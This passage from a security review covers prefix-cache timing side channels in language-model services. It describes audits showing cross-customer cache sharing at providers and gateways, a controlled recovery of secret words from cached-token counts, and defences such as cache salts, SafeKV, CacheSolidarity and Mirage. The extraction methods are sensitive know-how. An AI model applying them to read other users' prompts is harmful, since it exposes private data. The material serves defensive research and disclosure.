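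Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The attack requires padding that exactly matches the length of the victim's hidden text, but an estimate accurate to 30 tokens either way leaves about 60 possible lengths. The published measurements also relate delay to the length of text in the request being timed, not the length of hidden text in someone else's earlier request. In one test, the observer knew the whole template except for a medical condition, and a correct guess cut the delay from 1,155 to 98 milliseconds. With that guess, the observer's request exactly matches the victim's from the first token onwards, so an ordinary prefix hit could explain the result.

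### What makes the signal usable

A longer match saves more time. Addagada measured this with Qwen2.5-7B on vLLM 0.26.0 and an A100. With 2,119 shared tokens, a cache hit reduced the time to first token from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds. With 1,447 shared tokens, the time fell from 104.1 to 38.7 milliseconds. The saving was about 0.05 milliseconds per shared token, close to Song and colleagues' estimate for a model of that size. Addagada took these times from the server's own counters, so a remote customer would also have to deal with network variation.

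Larger models and slower hardware strengthen the signal because each uncached token takes longer to process. With llama.cpp and a 3-billion-parameter model on an Apple M4, a cache hit on 781 tokens reduced the delay from 1,861 to 173 milliseconds. This saved more than 2 milliseconds per token, with a model less than half the size. Zheng and colleagues also found a clear difference between hits and misses for three models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and on several types of GPU.

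Long documents are the easiest to detect remotely. Song and colleagues built a summarising application on a commercial service and tested whether they could tell if someone had already submitted a particular document of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens. They were right 89 percent of the time on average, using one timing measurement per document.

Server load weakens the attacks in two ways. Waiting and competition for the GPU make delays more variable, which hinders EarlyBird and InputSnatch. PromptPeek avoids much of this problem because it uses the order of replies. New requests also push the victim's text out of the cache, which limits how many guesses any of the attacks can make. A larger cache, or one that spills into host memory or onto disk, gives the attacker more time.

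A large service also spreads requests over many servers, and a guess can produce a hit only if it reaches a server with access to the victim's cached text. Some services make better use of the cache by sending requests with the same opening to the same server, which makes a guess that begins like the victim's prompt more likely to reach the right one.

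## Testing commercial services for shared caches

Timing attacks on other people's prompts work only if customers share a prefix cache, and commercial providers don't always disclose whether theirs is shared. Anyone with two accounts can test this from outside. Researchers tested providers directly in 2024, and in 2025 and 2026 they also tested gateways, which pass customers' requests on to several providers.

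### A statistical test for caching

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared response times under two procedures. (They are not the Gu and colleagues who studied MIG.) Each prompt was a string of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, which common tokenizers turn into 5,000 tokens. To produce a cache miss, they sent a new random prompt. The chance that two such prompts begin with the same 15 letters is below $10^{-25}$, so a match with older text was practically impossible.

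To try to produce a cache hit, a "victim" account sent a random prompt between 1 and 25 times. An "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens and a different ending. Each request asked for a single output token, so the response time was the time to first token.

The null hypothesis is that nothing the service stores from the victim's prompt affects how quickly it answers the attacker. If that is true, both procedures produce only misses, and their response times follow the same distribution. The researchers collected 250 times from each procedure in random order and compared them with a two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let $F_{\text{hit}}(t)$ be the share of responses in the hit procedure that arrived within time $t$, and $F_{\text{miss}}(t)$ the same share for the miss procedure. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

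$$D = \max_t\,\bigl[F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t)\bigr]$$

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. With $n$ measurements per procedure, it is roughly $e^{-nD^2}$. Suppose each procedure has 250 measurements, and 60 percent of responses in the hit procedure arrive within 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 percent in the miss procedure. If no other cutoff time gives a larger gap, $D$ is 0.4 and the p-value is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. Gu and colleagues required a p-value below $10^{-8}$, or lower still when they ran several tests on one service, so the gap had to be at least 27 or 28 percentage points. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, which helps because network delays are irregular.

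The researchers varied the victim and attacker accounts to find out how widely the service shared its cache. They first used one account for both roles, then two users in the same organization (a group of users with common billing), and finally users in different organizations. They moved to the next level only if they detected caching at the previous one. At the highest number of victim requests, a test of a chat model used about 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

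### Sharing in 2024

Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024. They detected caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache among all customers. The table lists the services where they found caching. Average precision measures how well response time separates the two procedures, where guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| Provider and model | Widest sharing detected | Victim requests needed | Average precision |
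|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 25 | 0.80 |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 5 | 0.84 |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 1 | 0.77 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 5 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 25 | 0.78 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 1 | 0.90 |
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | All customers | 1 | 1.00 |
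| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | One organization | 1 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | One organization | 1 | 0.79 |

Replicate's p-value across accounts was $8.6 \times 10^{-150}$, the smallest possible with 250 measurements per procedure, so every response in its hit procedure must have been faster than every response in its miss procedure. The two embedding services, which turn text into lists of numbers for search, needed 25 victim requests, perhaps because they spread requests over several servers with separate caches. On three of the services, precision was fairly stable for prompts above about 1,000 tokens but fell towards chance for very short ones.

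Anthropic and OpenAI had already documented that their chat models shared caches only within an organization, and the test results matched this. The test also showed that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small reused work for prompts with the same beginning but different endings. A transformer can do this only if no token attends to later ones, so the model had to be decoder-only if it was a transformer, a detail OpenAI had not published.

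The researchers informed the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper appeared in February 2025.

### One organization for many customers

Giving each organization its own cache protects customers less when many of them reach a provider through the same organization. OpenRouter, a widely used gateway, normally forwards requests with its own provider credentials, so its customers appear to the provider as a single organization.

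*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. Requests from the test accounts went directly to each provider, then through OpenRouter with its default credentials, and then through OpenRouter with the accounts' own provider keys. Fahey used the same significance threshold as Gu and colleagues, with prompts of 4,096 random tokens that shared their first 3,891 tokens, and recorded the number of cached tokens reported in each response. Providers report this number because they charge less for cached input, and it can reveal a cache hit that timing misses.

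The table shows the tests between two accounts.

| Provider | Direct | OpenRouter, default credentials | OpenRouter, own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | p = 0.0083, no cached tokens | p = 0.0017, 100% hit rate in reported counts | p = 0.69, no cached tokens |
| Fireworks | p = 0.61 | p = 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | p = 0.61 |
| OpenAI | p = 0.69, no cached tokens | p = 0.61, cached tokens in 4.8% of requests | p = 0.16, no cached tokens |

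Fahey's text gives a range of 0.13 to 0.69 for the direct tests between accounts, but the 0.13 matches OpenAI's test within one account, and the detailed results list 0.0083 for Groq. None of these values is near the threshold, so the discrepancies don't change the conclusion that direct access showed no sharing.

The clearest timing evidence comes from Fireworks. Response times for requests sent directly to Fireworks showed caching within one account but not between two. When requests went through OpenRouter with its default credentials, the second account's prompts took 0.386 seconds on average if they matched the first account's, compared with 0.428 seconds if they were new.

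Timing was inconclusive for Groq, but the reported counts showed that one OpenRouter customer's text produced cache hits for another. The 100 percent rate may cover only the responses that included a count. Groq's timing was also odd in the direct test within one account, where hits took longer on average than misses.

The OpenAI result is weaker. Fahey's rule required cached tokens in more than half of the requests, but they appeared in only 4.8 percent, or about 12 of 250. Still, thousands of random letters don't match by accident, so some cached text did cross between accounts. Timing could not confirm or rule this out, because it failed to detect OpenAI's caching even within one account.

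Fahey told OpenRouter about the problem on 14 November 2025 and sent a draft paper in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but didn't respond after Fahey sent an invitation to the repository.

### Where gateways lose a customer's identity

Using one's own key stopped the sharing, but it can also change the route, the available capacity and the way the gateway schedules requests. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, set out to find the exact step at which customers merge. (They are not the group behind SpliceLeak.)

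Their test relies on reported cached tokens and needs only four requests:

1. Customer A sends a long random prompt.
2. Customer B sends the same prompt.
3. Customer A sends it again.
4. Customer B sends an unrelated random prompt.

If the counts are $[0, h, h, 0]$, with $h$ above zero, B read from a cache entry that A created. If they are $[0, 0, h, 0]$, A's prompt was in the cache but B could not reach it on that route. If the third count is zero, caching may not have worked at all, so the test is inconclusive.

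To trace the cause, Sun and colleagues read the source code of several open-source gateways and predicted which identity each would present to the provider. They then recorded outgoing requests to confirm the predictions. Finally, they changed one part of that identity at a time and repeated the test with a real model.

They ran five gateways: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. By default, none tied a customer to a particular provider credential, though an operator could configure any of them to do so. Three chose a credential separately for each request, so buying more credentials would spread each customer's prompts over more caches without separating the customers. When two customers shared a credential, all five gateways exposed each customer's cached text to the other, with both OpenAI and Anthropic models.

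The controlled changes identified several places where separation can fail:

- At one provider, customers shared a cache in five of five trials when they had the same credential and the same namespace, a label that divides the cache. Changing either one stopped the sharing in all five trials.
- In a pool of two credentials, customers shared a cache in all three trials where the gateway chose the same credential for both, and in none of the three where it chose different ones.
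- When one gateway forwarded requests to another, the second could overwrite the label that had kept customers apart.
- Sub2API separated customers on its route to Grok models but not on its general OpenAI-style route, so a single product can be safe on one path and leaky on another.

Sun and colleagues also tested live services. On one OpenRouter route, the cache was shared in all five tests with OpenRouter's credentials and in none of the five with separate customer keys. They then selected 28 closed models from OpenRouter's popularity rankings for one week in the summer of 2026. Twelve had at least one route that leaked between accounts, one tested negative, 11 were inconclusive and four were not tested. The 12 models accounted for 33.7 percent of the 28 models' token volume and 7.1 percent of OpenRouter's total. These percentages don't measure the proportion of requests at risk, because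 a model can have many routes and the study used one pair of accounts.

They found leaks at five of six other live gateways. At two of the five, both running Sub2API, few of the valid tests were positive (2 of 9 and 1 of 8).

### Reading the results

A positive result shows that one account's request affected what another account could observe on a particular route at a particular time. A cache hit doesn't show who sent the text, though it may be enough to identify the sender if only a few customers share the cache.

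Timing tests leave slightly more room for other explanations than tests based on cached-token counts. In the 2024 audit, each attempt to get a cache hit followed a burst of victim requests, which might have sped up the service in some other way. However, the same procedure found no difference between organizations for Anthropic or for OpenAI's chat model, so such a speedup is unlikely to explain the seven positive results. The fourth request in the later test checks for this problem directly by using an unrelated prompt, which should show no cached tokens.

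A negative result is harder to interpret. In the 2024 audit, DeepSeek's response times showed no significant difference, even though the cached tokens it reported confirmed that the researchers were producing hits. The second request may also reach a different server or arrive after the entry has expired. A gateway can prevent caching entirely. Anthropic warns users of its coding tool that what stays cached behind a gateway depends on how the gateway handles the markers that request caching.

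Repeating a test reduces the risk of missing a leak but doesn't remove it. If customers share a cache in 2 of every 9 tests, as at one of the Sub2API services, and the tests are independent, five tests will all miss the sharing about 28 percent of the time. A test within one account is also essential, because without it a tester can't tell a broken cache from a private one.

Tests can also become outdated. The first two studies used prompts with the same opening and different endings. According to its current guide, OpenAI now saves the cache for GPT-5.6 and later models at the end of a message by default, and a later prompt must match everything up to that point. A single message that matches for 95 percent of its length would therefore produce no hit, even within one account. The four-request test avoids this problem by repeating the whole prompt.

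### From a hit to someone's words

Gu and colleagues tried to extend known text one token at a time on commercial services, but they could not reliably detect a single extra cached token. Cache hits on their own earlier guesses also made the measurements hard to repeat.

Sun and colleagues overcame both problems in one controlled case by using exact cached-token counts. Their own victim account sent a known text of about 960 words, followed by eight secret words. The attacker account had four candidates for each secret word, including the right one, which gave $4^8 = 65{,}536$ possible sequences, or 16 bits of information.

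The target was a Grok model behind a live gateway. At the first position, the provider reported 1,126 cached tokens for each of the three wrong words and 1,127 for the right one. To rule out cache hits on its own guesses, the attacker also sent each candidate after a second version of the text, which began with different marker words and had never been sent by the victim. The provider reported 1,141 cached tokens for these reference requests. Subtracting that count gave each wrong word a score of $-15$ and the right one $-14$. The attacker then added the right word to the known text and moved to the next position.

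The method recovered all eight words. When the researchers repeated the full procedure without the victim's prompt, all candidates tied. The attack took 128 requests, and the victim's requests and the repeat brought the total to 258. The whole experiment lasted about 54 seconds.

This is still far from reading a stranger's prompt, because the attacker would not have a list of four possible words for each position. In two further live runs with eight candidates, the right word stood out at all seven positions tested, but both runs stopped early because one wrong candidate unexpectedly missed the cache. Sun and colleagues estimate that extracting a 12-word cryptocurrency recovery phrase, drawn from a public list of 2,048 words, would take 136,034 requests with the same checks. They did not attempt this on a live service and found no stable setting for recovering arbitrary text.

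The method depends heavily on how precise the counts are. In simulations with exact counts, it recovered all 16 test phrases. When the researchers rounded the counts down to even numbers, it identified only about half of the words and completed none of the phrases. Of 11 Grok models on one gateway, only one consistently showed changes of a single token, and two reported counts in blocks of 128. OpenAI also rounds counts down to multiples of 128 for models before GPT-5.6. For newer models, an attacker would normally have to guess the rest of a message before seeing any change.

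These obstacles do much less to protect text that an attacker already has, such as a leaked system prompt or a particular contract. Services often cache only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, but coding agents' prompts usually exceed that length before the user types anything. Sun and colleagues examined 17 published prompts from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and each began with between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens that an attacker could predict.

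### Keeping customers separate

Sun and colleagues propose two remedies for gateways. A gateway can give each customer a separate account, workspace or project, provided that the provider does not share cached text between them. Otherwise, it can attach a secret label to each customer's requests. The label must reach the provider's cache every time the cache stores or looks up text, including when a request is retried or transferred to another gateway.

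The gateway should compute the label as a keyed hash of the customer's identity, using a key that customers don't have. A label that customers choose is weaker, because an attacker who sends the same value can share the victim's cache. In three trials with NewAPI and a real OpenAI model, labels from the gateway stopped all sharing between customers, while each customer could still reuse their own text. When one customer copied another's label, sharing occurred in all three trials.

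Sun and colleagues estimated input costs by combining 5,713 requests from public chat logs with agent prompts. When a label separated customers' caches from the first token of every prompt, input cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as with a shared cache, because customers could no longer reuse the same long agent instructions. Placing the label after those public instructions raised the cost by only 1.7 to 2.5 percent, but the operator must correctly classify everything before the label as public to avoid exposing private text.

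Separate provider accounts keep a gateway's customers apart only if there are enough accounts for all of them. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide states that caches are separate for each workspace on Anthropic's own service, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry. Sun and colleagues report a limit of 100 workspaces per organization, so a gateway with more customers than that must put some of them in the same workspace or use several organizations. For Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, Anthropic describes separation only between organizations. Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* page describes a narrower boundary, the individual project, so a customer who relies on separation between projects should test it.

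OpenAI's guide states that organizations never share caches and that caches do not cross between processing regions. Sun and colleagues report that OpenAI creates additional organizations only on request, which makes it impractical for a gateway to have a separate organization for each customer. Their August 2026 paper found that no provider they had measured offered customers a label with a security guarantee. At the time, OpenAI described its `prompt_cache_key` field as a way to influence routing.

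By late November 2026, OpenAI's guide recommended separate keys for separate users, saying that this helps prevent them from probing each other's cache hits. The guide mostly describes the benefit as separate "cache accounting", though it also states that the key separates reuse. Separate accounting alone would hide the reported counts but leave the difference in response time, which only separate reuse would remove. A gateway still has to set the key for each customer and pass it on, and the version of LiteLLM that Sun and colleagues tested dropped the key.

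## Restricting which customers share a cache, and what it costs

The most reliable way to stop customers from detecting each other's prompts is to give each one a separate prefix cache, but this wastes memory and computation. Suppose 100 customers use the same 2,000-token system prompt with Llama-3.1-8B. A shared cache stores it once, in about 0.26 GB. Separate caches take about 26 GB, roughly 40 percent of the memory that an 80 GB GPU has left after loading the model. The server must also compute each copy. An A100 running at full speed needs about 0.1 seconds for one copy and 10 seconds for all 100, assuming two operations per parameter for each token.

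Researchers have therefore looked for defences that keep some of the sharing. Some defences isolate only private text, some isolate only text that someone appears to be probing, and others leave the cache shared but hide its effect on response times.

### What full isolation costs in practice

Customers with separate caches can still reuse their own earlier text, so they lose only the reuse of text they have in common with others. Chu and colleagues measured both kinds of reuse on three public datasets. In a dataset of multi-turn chats, the reuse rate was 31.5 percent within a user's own requests and 9.5 percent between users. In a dataset of task prompts, it was zero within users and 63.1 percent between them, so separate caches would have removed all the reuse.

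Compared with a fully shared cache, separate caches increased the time to first token by 2.3 to 8.9 percent for Llama-2-13B and by 8.3 to 38.9 percent for Llama-2-70B. Larger models slow down more because they take longer to recompute each token.

How much separate caches slow responses also depends on the server's load. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran Llama-3-8B on NVIDIA A40 GPUs for 64 customers whose prompts began with the same long prefix. At 8 requests per second, the median time to first token was 86 milliseconds with a shared cache and 88 with separate ones. At 16 requests per second, it was 542 milliseconds with a shared cache and 1,858 with separate ones. A GPU with spare capacity can absorb the extra computation that separate caches require, but on a nearly full GPU that computation makes requests queue, which delays everyone.

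### Cache salts and KVGov

vLLM lets operators separate caches with a salt, a value that the server adds to the hash of a request's first block:

$$h_0 = H(s,\ \text{tokens}_{0..B-1})$$

Here $s$ is the salt and $B$ is the number of tokens in a block. Each later hash includes the one before it, so requests with different salts have no matching blocks, even if their text is identical. Salting is still optional in vLLM. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM added it after the disclosure of CVE-2025-46570, a timing flaw in its prefix cache.

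A salt separates groups of users, but users within a group still share a cache. If a company uses one salt for all its employees, they reuse each other's cached text and can also probe each other's prompts. Giving each employee a different salt prevents this probing, but the server must then cache a separate copy of any common instructions for each employee.

Addagada's KVGov computes the salt from the customer's authenticated identity and a secret key held by the server. This adds about 1.3 microseconds per request, so nearly all the overhead comes from customers no longer sharing cached entries with each other. The server must be able to identify the customer, which may not be possible if requests arrive through a gateway.

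In Addagada's simulations, KVGov reduced the success rate of the PromptPeek, EarlyBird and InputSnatch attacks from 100 percent to zero. Addagada acknowledges that both numbers follow from how the simulations work. KVGov's time to first token, throughput and hit rate have not been measured on a real server.

The simulations of KVGov's other policies are more informative. Keeping prompts with detected personal information out of the cache left InputSnatch at 90.5 percent and PromptPeek at 100 percent. The attacks still reached 9.8 and 19.5 percent when the cache was emptied at the end of each session, a partial defence Addagada used for comparison, because the attacker could probe during a session. KVGov also directs a limited number of audits to the customers with the most valuable data. With ten customers and five audits, this reduced an attacker's expected gain by 12.6 percent compared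 with random audits.

Addagada also proposes adding the salt later in the prompt, at the first block that may contain private text. Customers would then share only the blocks before it. For a 2,000-token shared opening followed by 119 private tokens, Addagada estimates a time to first token of 41.2 milliseconds, compared with 32.8 for a full match and 149.6 for no match. This would keep about 93 percent of the time that a full match saves. The estimate is extrapolated from measurements on an A100. vLLM has no setting for where the salt goes.

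Placing the salt after the shared opening protects what customers type but not the opening. An attacker could still guess a company's secret system prompt piece by piece, as in EarlyBird.

### SafeKV: separating private text

SafeKV, which Chu and colleagues built on SGLang, tries to find private text automatically. Every new cache block starts as private, and the server records which customer created it. When a request's text matches a private block, the server reuses the block only if the request comes from the same customer. Otherwise, reuse stops at that block.

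Meanwhile, a background process looks for private information in the text:

1. Fixed rules search for recognisable formats such as email addresses and phone numbers, and for words on the operator's list.
2. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, looks for private details that the rules missed.
3. If the small model is unsure, the main model examines the text together with the recent conversation.

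If the checks find nothing private, the server makes the block available to everyone. The checks run in the background, so a slow one delays sharing but not the customer's response. The rules took about 0.1 milliseconds per prompt, and the small model took 113 to 125 milliseconds. Fewer than 8 percent of requests reached the third step.

The rules alone were right 37 to 39 percent of the time on a multilingual set of personal data. The small model was right about 97 percent of the time on the same kind of text, but only about half the time on longer prompts where privacy depended on context. DeepSeek-R1, used for the third step, was right more than 90 percent of the time on those longer prompts.

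Chu and colleagues calculate the chance of exposing a private block by multiplying the rates at which the three steps miss private text. This makes the risk look very small, but it assumes that every block goes through all three steps. If the small model misclassifies a block with high confidence, the text never reaches the main model.

Customers lose some cache reuse when SafeKV labels harmless text as private. Private text that it labels as harmless is as exposed as it would be in an ordinary shared cache. Pennas and colleagues tested their own version of SafeKV, built from its published description, and found that it missed secrets in about 3 percent of prompts, including "I pick up insulin weekly" and an email address spelled out in words. A service handling 100,000 such prompts a day would leave about 3,000 exposed, and a person whose phrasing the detector tends to miss could be exposed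 repeatedly.

SafeKV has a safeguard against such mistakes. It divides the number of customers who reuse a block by the number of times they reuse it, and makes the block private again if this ratio looks suspicious. However, the paper says in one place that a high ratio triggers the safeguard if few customers used the block before, and in another that a persistently low ratio does. The difference matters because an attacker with one account would produce a low ratio, while an attacker with many accounts could produce a high one.

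Chu and colleagues report that SafeKV kept the attacker from telling hits from misses in more than 94 percent of test periods on average. They give no such figure for an undefended server. In a separate test, hits and misses had clearly different timings until the safeguard acted, after which the attacker did no better than chance.

Chu and colleagues measured performance on eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs, using multi-turn chats with added personal data. With Qwen3-235B, separate caches increased the time to first token by 50.4 percent, while SafeKV increased it by 11.7 percent. With DeepSeek-R1, the increases were 118 and 34.3 percent. Across three workloads at 16 requests per second, SafeKV's throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of separate caches. They give no cache hit rates.

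A simpler policy shares only the system prompt and keeps each customer's own text separate. When all requests began with the same system prompt of about 8,000 tokens, this policy was slightly faster than SafeKV. SafeKV's detection is therefore most useful when customers' requests also share a lot of other text.

### CacheSolidarity: cutting off suspicious reuse

CacheSolidarity looks for the pattern that a guessing attack creates, in which a second customer's request matches the start of someone else's prompt and then diverges. It does this without examining what the text means. Promptfoo's *LLM Prefix Cache Reconstruction*, an entry in a catalogue of vulnerabilities, lists the paper as *PrefixWall*, probably an earlier title, since the version of 30 October 2026 uses CacheSolidarity.

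The server stores a flag with each cache block and records which customer created the block. Suppose Alice sends a common template followed by her diagnosis, and Bob then sends the same template with a different diagnosis. He reuses the template's blocks, and the server flags the last block he matched. When Carol sends the template, she can also reuse it up to the flagged block. Beyond that, she can reuse only blocks that she created herself, so a correct guess at Alice's diagnosis no longer gives her a faster response.

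An attacker therefore gets at most one useful guess at what follows a template. A wrong guess sets the flag, and opening a new account doesn't clear the flag. If an ordinary customer has already set it, the attacker gets no useful guesses.

CacheSolidarity doesn't protect a secret in a prompt's first block, because there is no earlier block to flag. It also fails if the attacker is the first to reuse the template and guesses correctly on the first try. Pennas and colleagues simulated attacks on prompts from four public datasets. Between 0.01 and 1.35 percent of prompts had secrets in the first block, and the attacker guessed between 1.5 and 5 percent correctly on the first try. Overall, CacheSolidarity protected 96.1 percent of prompts, and their version of SafeKV protected 97.0 percent.

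The paper also includes a security theorem, but it proves very little. It shows that an attacker can't distinguish two caches that differ only in other customers' text if the attacker's request matches neither a first block nor an unflagged block. But in a prefix cache, a request that misses the first block also misses every later one, so the attacker would see only misses in both caches even without CacheSolidarity. The simulated attacks are better evidence for the defence.

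Pennas and colleagues ran their main performance tests with vLLM and Llama-2-13B on a 40 GB A100. Ten users each sent 100 requests based on real chat prompts, at a combined rate of 10 requests per second. Averaged over five workloads, CacheSolidarity's hit rate and time to first token were within 5 to 10 percent of those of a fully shared cache. Compared with separate caches for each user, it increased reuse by up to 70 percent and cut latency by up to 30 percent. When each user's prompts overlapped only with other users' prompts, separate caches had a hit rate of zero, while CacheSolidarity stayed close to full sharing. Pennas and colleagues don't report throughput.

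CacheSolidarity can also block harmless reuse. If someone sends the first part of a popular system prompt followed by different text, the server flags the point where the text departs from the system prompt. Other customers can then reuse the rest of the system prompt only from their own cached copies. An attacker could send such prompts deliberately to slow the service down.

To limit the slowdown, CacheSolidarity can switch itself off when response times for cache hits and misses overlap too much to tell apart. The operator sets the threshold for how much overlap is enough. In a ten-minute test, attacks stopped succeeding at thresholds of about 60 percent or higher. But even when single measurements overlap, an attacker might still succeed by averaging several of them or by using the order of responses instead.

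### Requiring longer matches

Song and colleagues, who developed EarlyBird, suggest sharing cached text only in groups of at least $K$ tokens, so that an attacker must guess $K$ tokens correctly before seeing any effect. They tested this in a simulation based on SGLang.

| Minimum match ($K$) | Recovery rate | Requests per recovered token | Requests per token, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
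| 1 token | 91.5% | 119 | 215 |
| 2 tokens | 81.0% | 109 | 287 |
| 3 tokens | 67.5% | 88 | 337 |
| 4 tokens | 49.0% | 63 | 471 |

As $K$ rises, the attack increasingly succeeds only on predictable text, which takes few guesses, so the number of requests per recovered token falls. But when failed attempts are included, as in the last column, the total effort more than doubles.

Song and colleagues expect grouping tokens to have little effect on performance, but they didn't measure it. With groups of four, a request has to recompute at most three matching tokens that it could otherwise have reused, which takes about 0.14 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100. vLLM already requires a much longer match because it uses blocks of 16 tokens, but this does little to protect short fields in known forms.

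A longer match also saves more time, which makes each correct guess easier to detect. In SGLang, the operator would have to change the scheduler too, so that shorter matches don't move a request up the queue.

### Why random delays average out

A server could also add a random delay to each response to hide whether the cache had a match. The EarlyBird paper doesn't propose this and notes that an attacker can reduce the effect of noise by repeating measurements.

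Suppose a hit is faster than a miss by $\Delta$ on average, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the attacker averages $n$ independent timings, the noise in the average shrinks to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With normally distributed noise and a cutoff halfway between the two averages, the error rate is

$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In Addagada's simulation, a hit takes 5 milliseconds, a miss takes 50, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. One timing would be wrong 13 percent of the time, but an average of four would be wrong only about 1 percent of the time.

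In the same simulation, noise reduced PromptPeek's success rate to 0.3 percent, but this may overstate the protection noise provides. The simulated attacker identified a prompt only if two sets of timings had a correlation of at least 0.85, and noise can easily push the correlation below that strict threshold. InputSnatch's success rate stayed at 100 percent because the simulated attacker could see directly whether a guess was in the cache. The real attack relies on timing, so noise would affect it too.

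Noise hides short matches better than long ones. A 16-token block saves about 0.7 milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, so with 20 milliseconds of noise, an attacker would need nearly 18,000 timings to reduce the error rate to 1 percent. On a 70-billion-parameter model, a block saves about 7 milliseconds, and about 180 timings would be enough. A match of 2,119 tokens saved 117 milliseconds in Addagada's test on an A100, so an attacker would be right more than 99 percent of the time after a single timing.

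As with EarlyBird, repeating a measurement is practical against a system prompt but much harder against another customer's one-off message.

Random delays also slow down ordinary customers. A delay spread evenly between 0 and 69 milliseconds has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds and an average of about 35. Adding that average would roughly double the 32.8 milliseconds that Addagada measured for a fully cached prompt. Making every hit look like a slow miss would hide the difference between hits and misses better, but Chu and colleagues point out that it would remove most of the time that caching saves, which can be up to 73 percent of the time to first token.

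### Mirage: delaying suspected attackers

Mirage, published in November 2026, applies such delays only to customers who appear to be guessing. It leaves the cache shared, although its full title describes it as "topology-aware isolation".

The operator first decides which prefixes are sensitive, such as the opening of a patient record. Mirage keeps a separate score for each logged-in customer on each of these prefixes. When a customer sends the prefix followed by new text, the score rises by 1, then falls by 0.5 percent per second. By default, repeating the same request doesn't raise the score. Mirage delays the response if the score is above 1, so a customer's first new continuation gets a normal response, but a second one sent soon afterwards is delayed.

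Mirage still lets the delayed request use the shared cache, but holds back the response for as long as a slow cache miss would take with a prompt of that length. It estimates this time as the 97th percentile of recent misses plus a 20 percent margin. It shifts all the output tokens by the same amount, because if it delayed only the first, the following ones would build up and arrive in a burst, revealing the delay. When several suspicious requests arrive together, Mirage also returns their responses in random order so that the order doesn't reveal a match.

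Yan and Zhang implemented Mirage in SGLang and tested it on 500 artificial medical prompts. They included OptiLeak, a newer attack that, like PromptPeek, uses the order of responses. The table shows success rates when the attacker could test up to 10,000 candidates.

| Attack | Model | Shared cache | Separate caches | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyBird | DeepSeek-14B | 92.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
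| EarlyBird | Llama-3-8B | 33.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| InputSnatch | DeepSeek-14B | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| InputSnatch | Llama-3-8B | 34.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| OptiLeak | DeepSeek-14B | 68.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OptiLeak | Llama-3-8B | 81.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On Llama-3-8B, a first request about a sensitive prefix took 150 milliseconds with Mirage and 149 without it. During an attack, Mirage increased the delay to 418 milliseconds. In the test with 64 customers and 16 requests per second, the time to first token was 611 milliseconds with Mirage, 542 with an undefended shared cache and 1,858 with separate caches. In a throughput test where 5 percent of traffic was sensitive, separate caches reached their limit near 14 requests per second. At 24 requests per second, Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches and matched the undefended server. Yan and Zhang report no hit rates,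 but Mirage doesn't change which requests can reuse cached text.

### What Mirage's proof guarantees

The proof sets a minimum number of requests for recovering a secret. Let $H$ be the attacker's uncertainty about the secret in bits, $N_1$ the number of requests that Mirage doesn't delay, and $\delta$ the largest advantage that any test could have in telling a delayed hit from a miss. Here $\delta = 0$ means that they look identical and $\delta = 1$ that the attacker can always tell them apart. To recover the secret with almost no chance of error, the attacker needs at least

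$$k \ge N_1 + \frac{H - N_1}{\delta}$$

requests. This treats each undelayed request as revealing at most one bit, although its exact timing could reveal more.

The result holds only if Mirage classifies the prefix as sensitive, counts all the attacker's guesses towards that same prefix, and is already delaying responses when it applies the limit $\delta$. The gaps between later tokens must also reveal nothing about the cache beyond what the first token's arrival time reveals. Finally, the value of $\delta$ must be correct, and it can't be derived from the proof.

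Yan and Zhang estimate $\delta$ at about 0.06 from how well a classifier could separate hits from misses. At that value, an attacker would need at least about 430 requests to recover a random eight-digit account number, which has 26.6 bits of uncertainty. A classifier that used only the gaps between output tokens did better on DeepSeek-14B, and the same conversion gives a $\delta$ of 0.26 and a minimum of about 100 requests. A real attack would need far more, because testing one account number at a time usually reveals much less than one bit. The proof therefore sets a low minimum, and the main evidence that Mirage works comes from the attack tests.

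The proof also covers repeated measurements. If each gives the attacker an advantage of at most $\delta$, then $R$ of them together give at most $1-(1-\delta)^R$. For $\delta = 0.06$ and $R = 20$ this limit is 0.71, although Yan and Zhang call the growth negligible. Their test was more reassuring, since the classifier behind the 0.06 estimate already used 20 timings per candidate and still did little better than chance.

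### The guesses Mirage allows

By default, Mirage gives each customer one undelayed response per sensitive prefix, which may be all an attacker needs to learn whether someone recently asked about a particular account. Anonymous users share one score, but each logged-in customer has a separate one, so an attacker with 60 registered accounts could test 60 possible diagnoses without delay. The operator can delay the first request too, but this increased an ordinary customer's wait from about 150 to 417 milliseconds.

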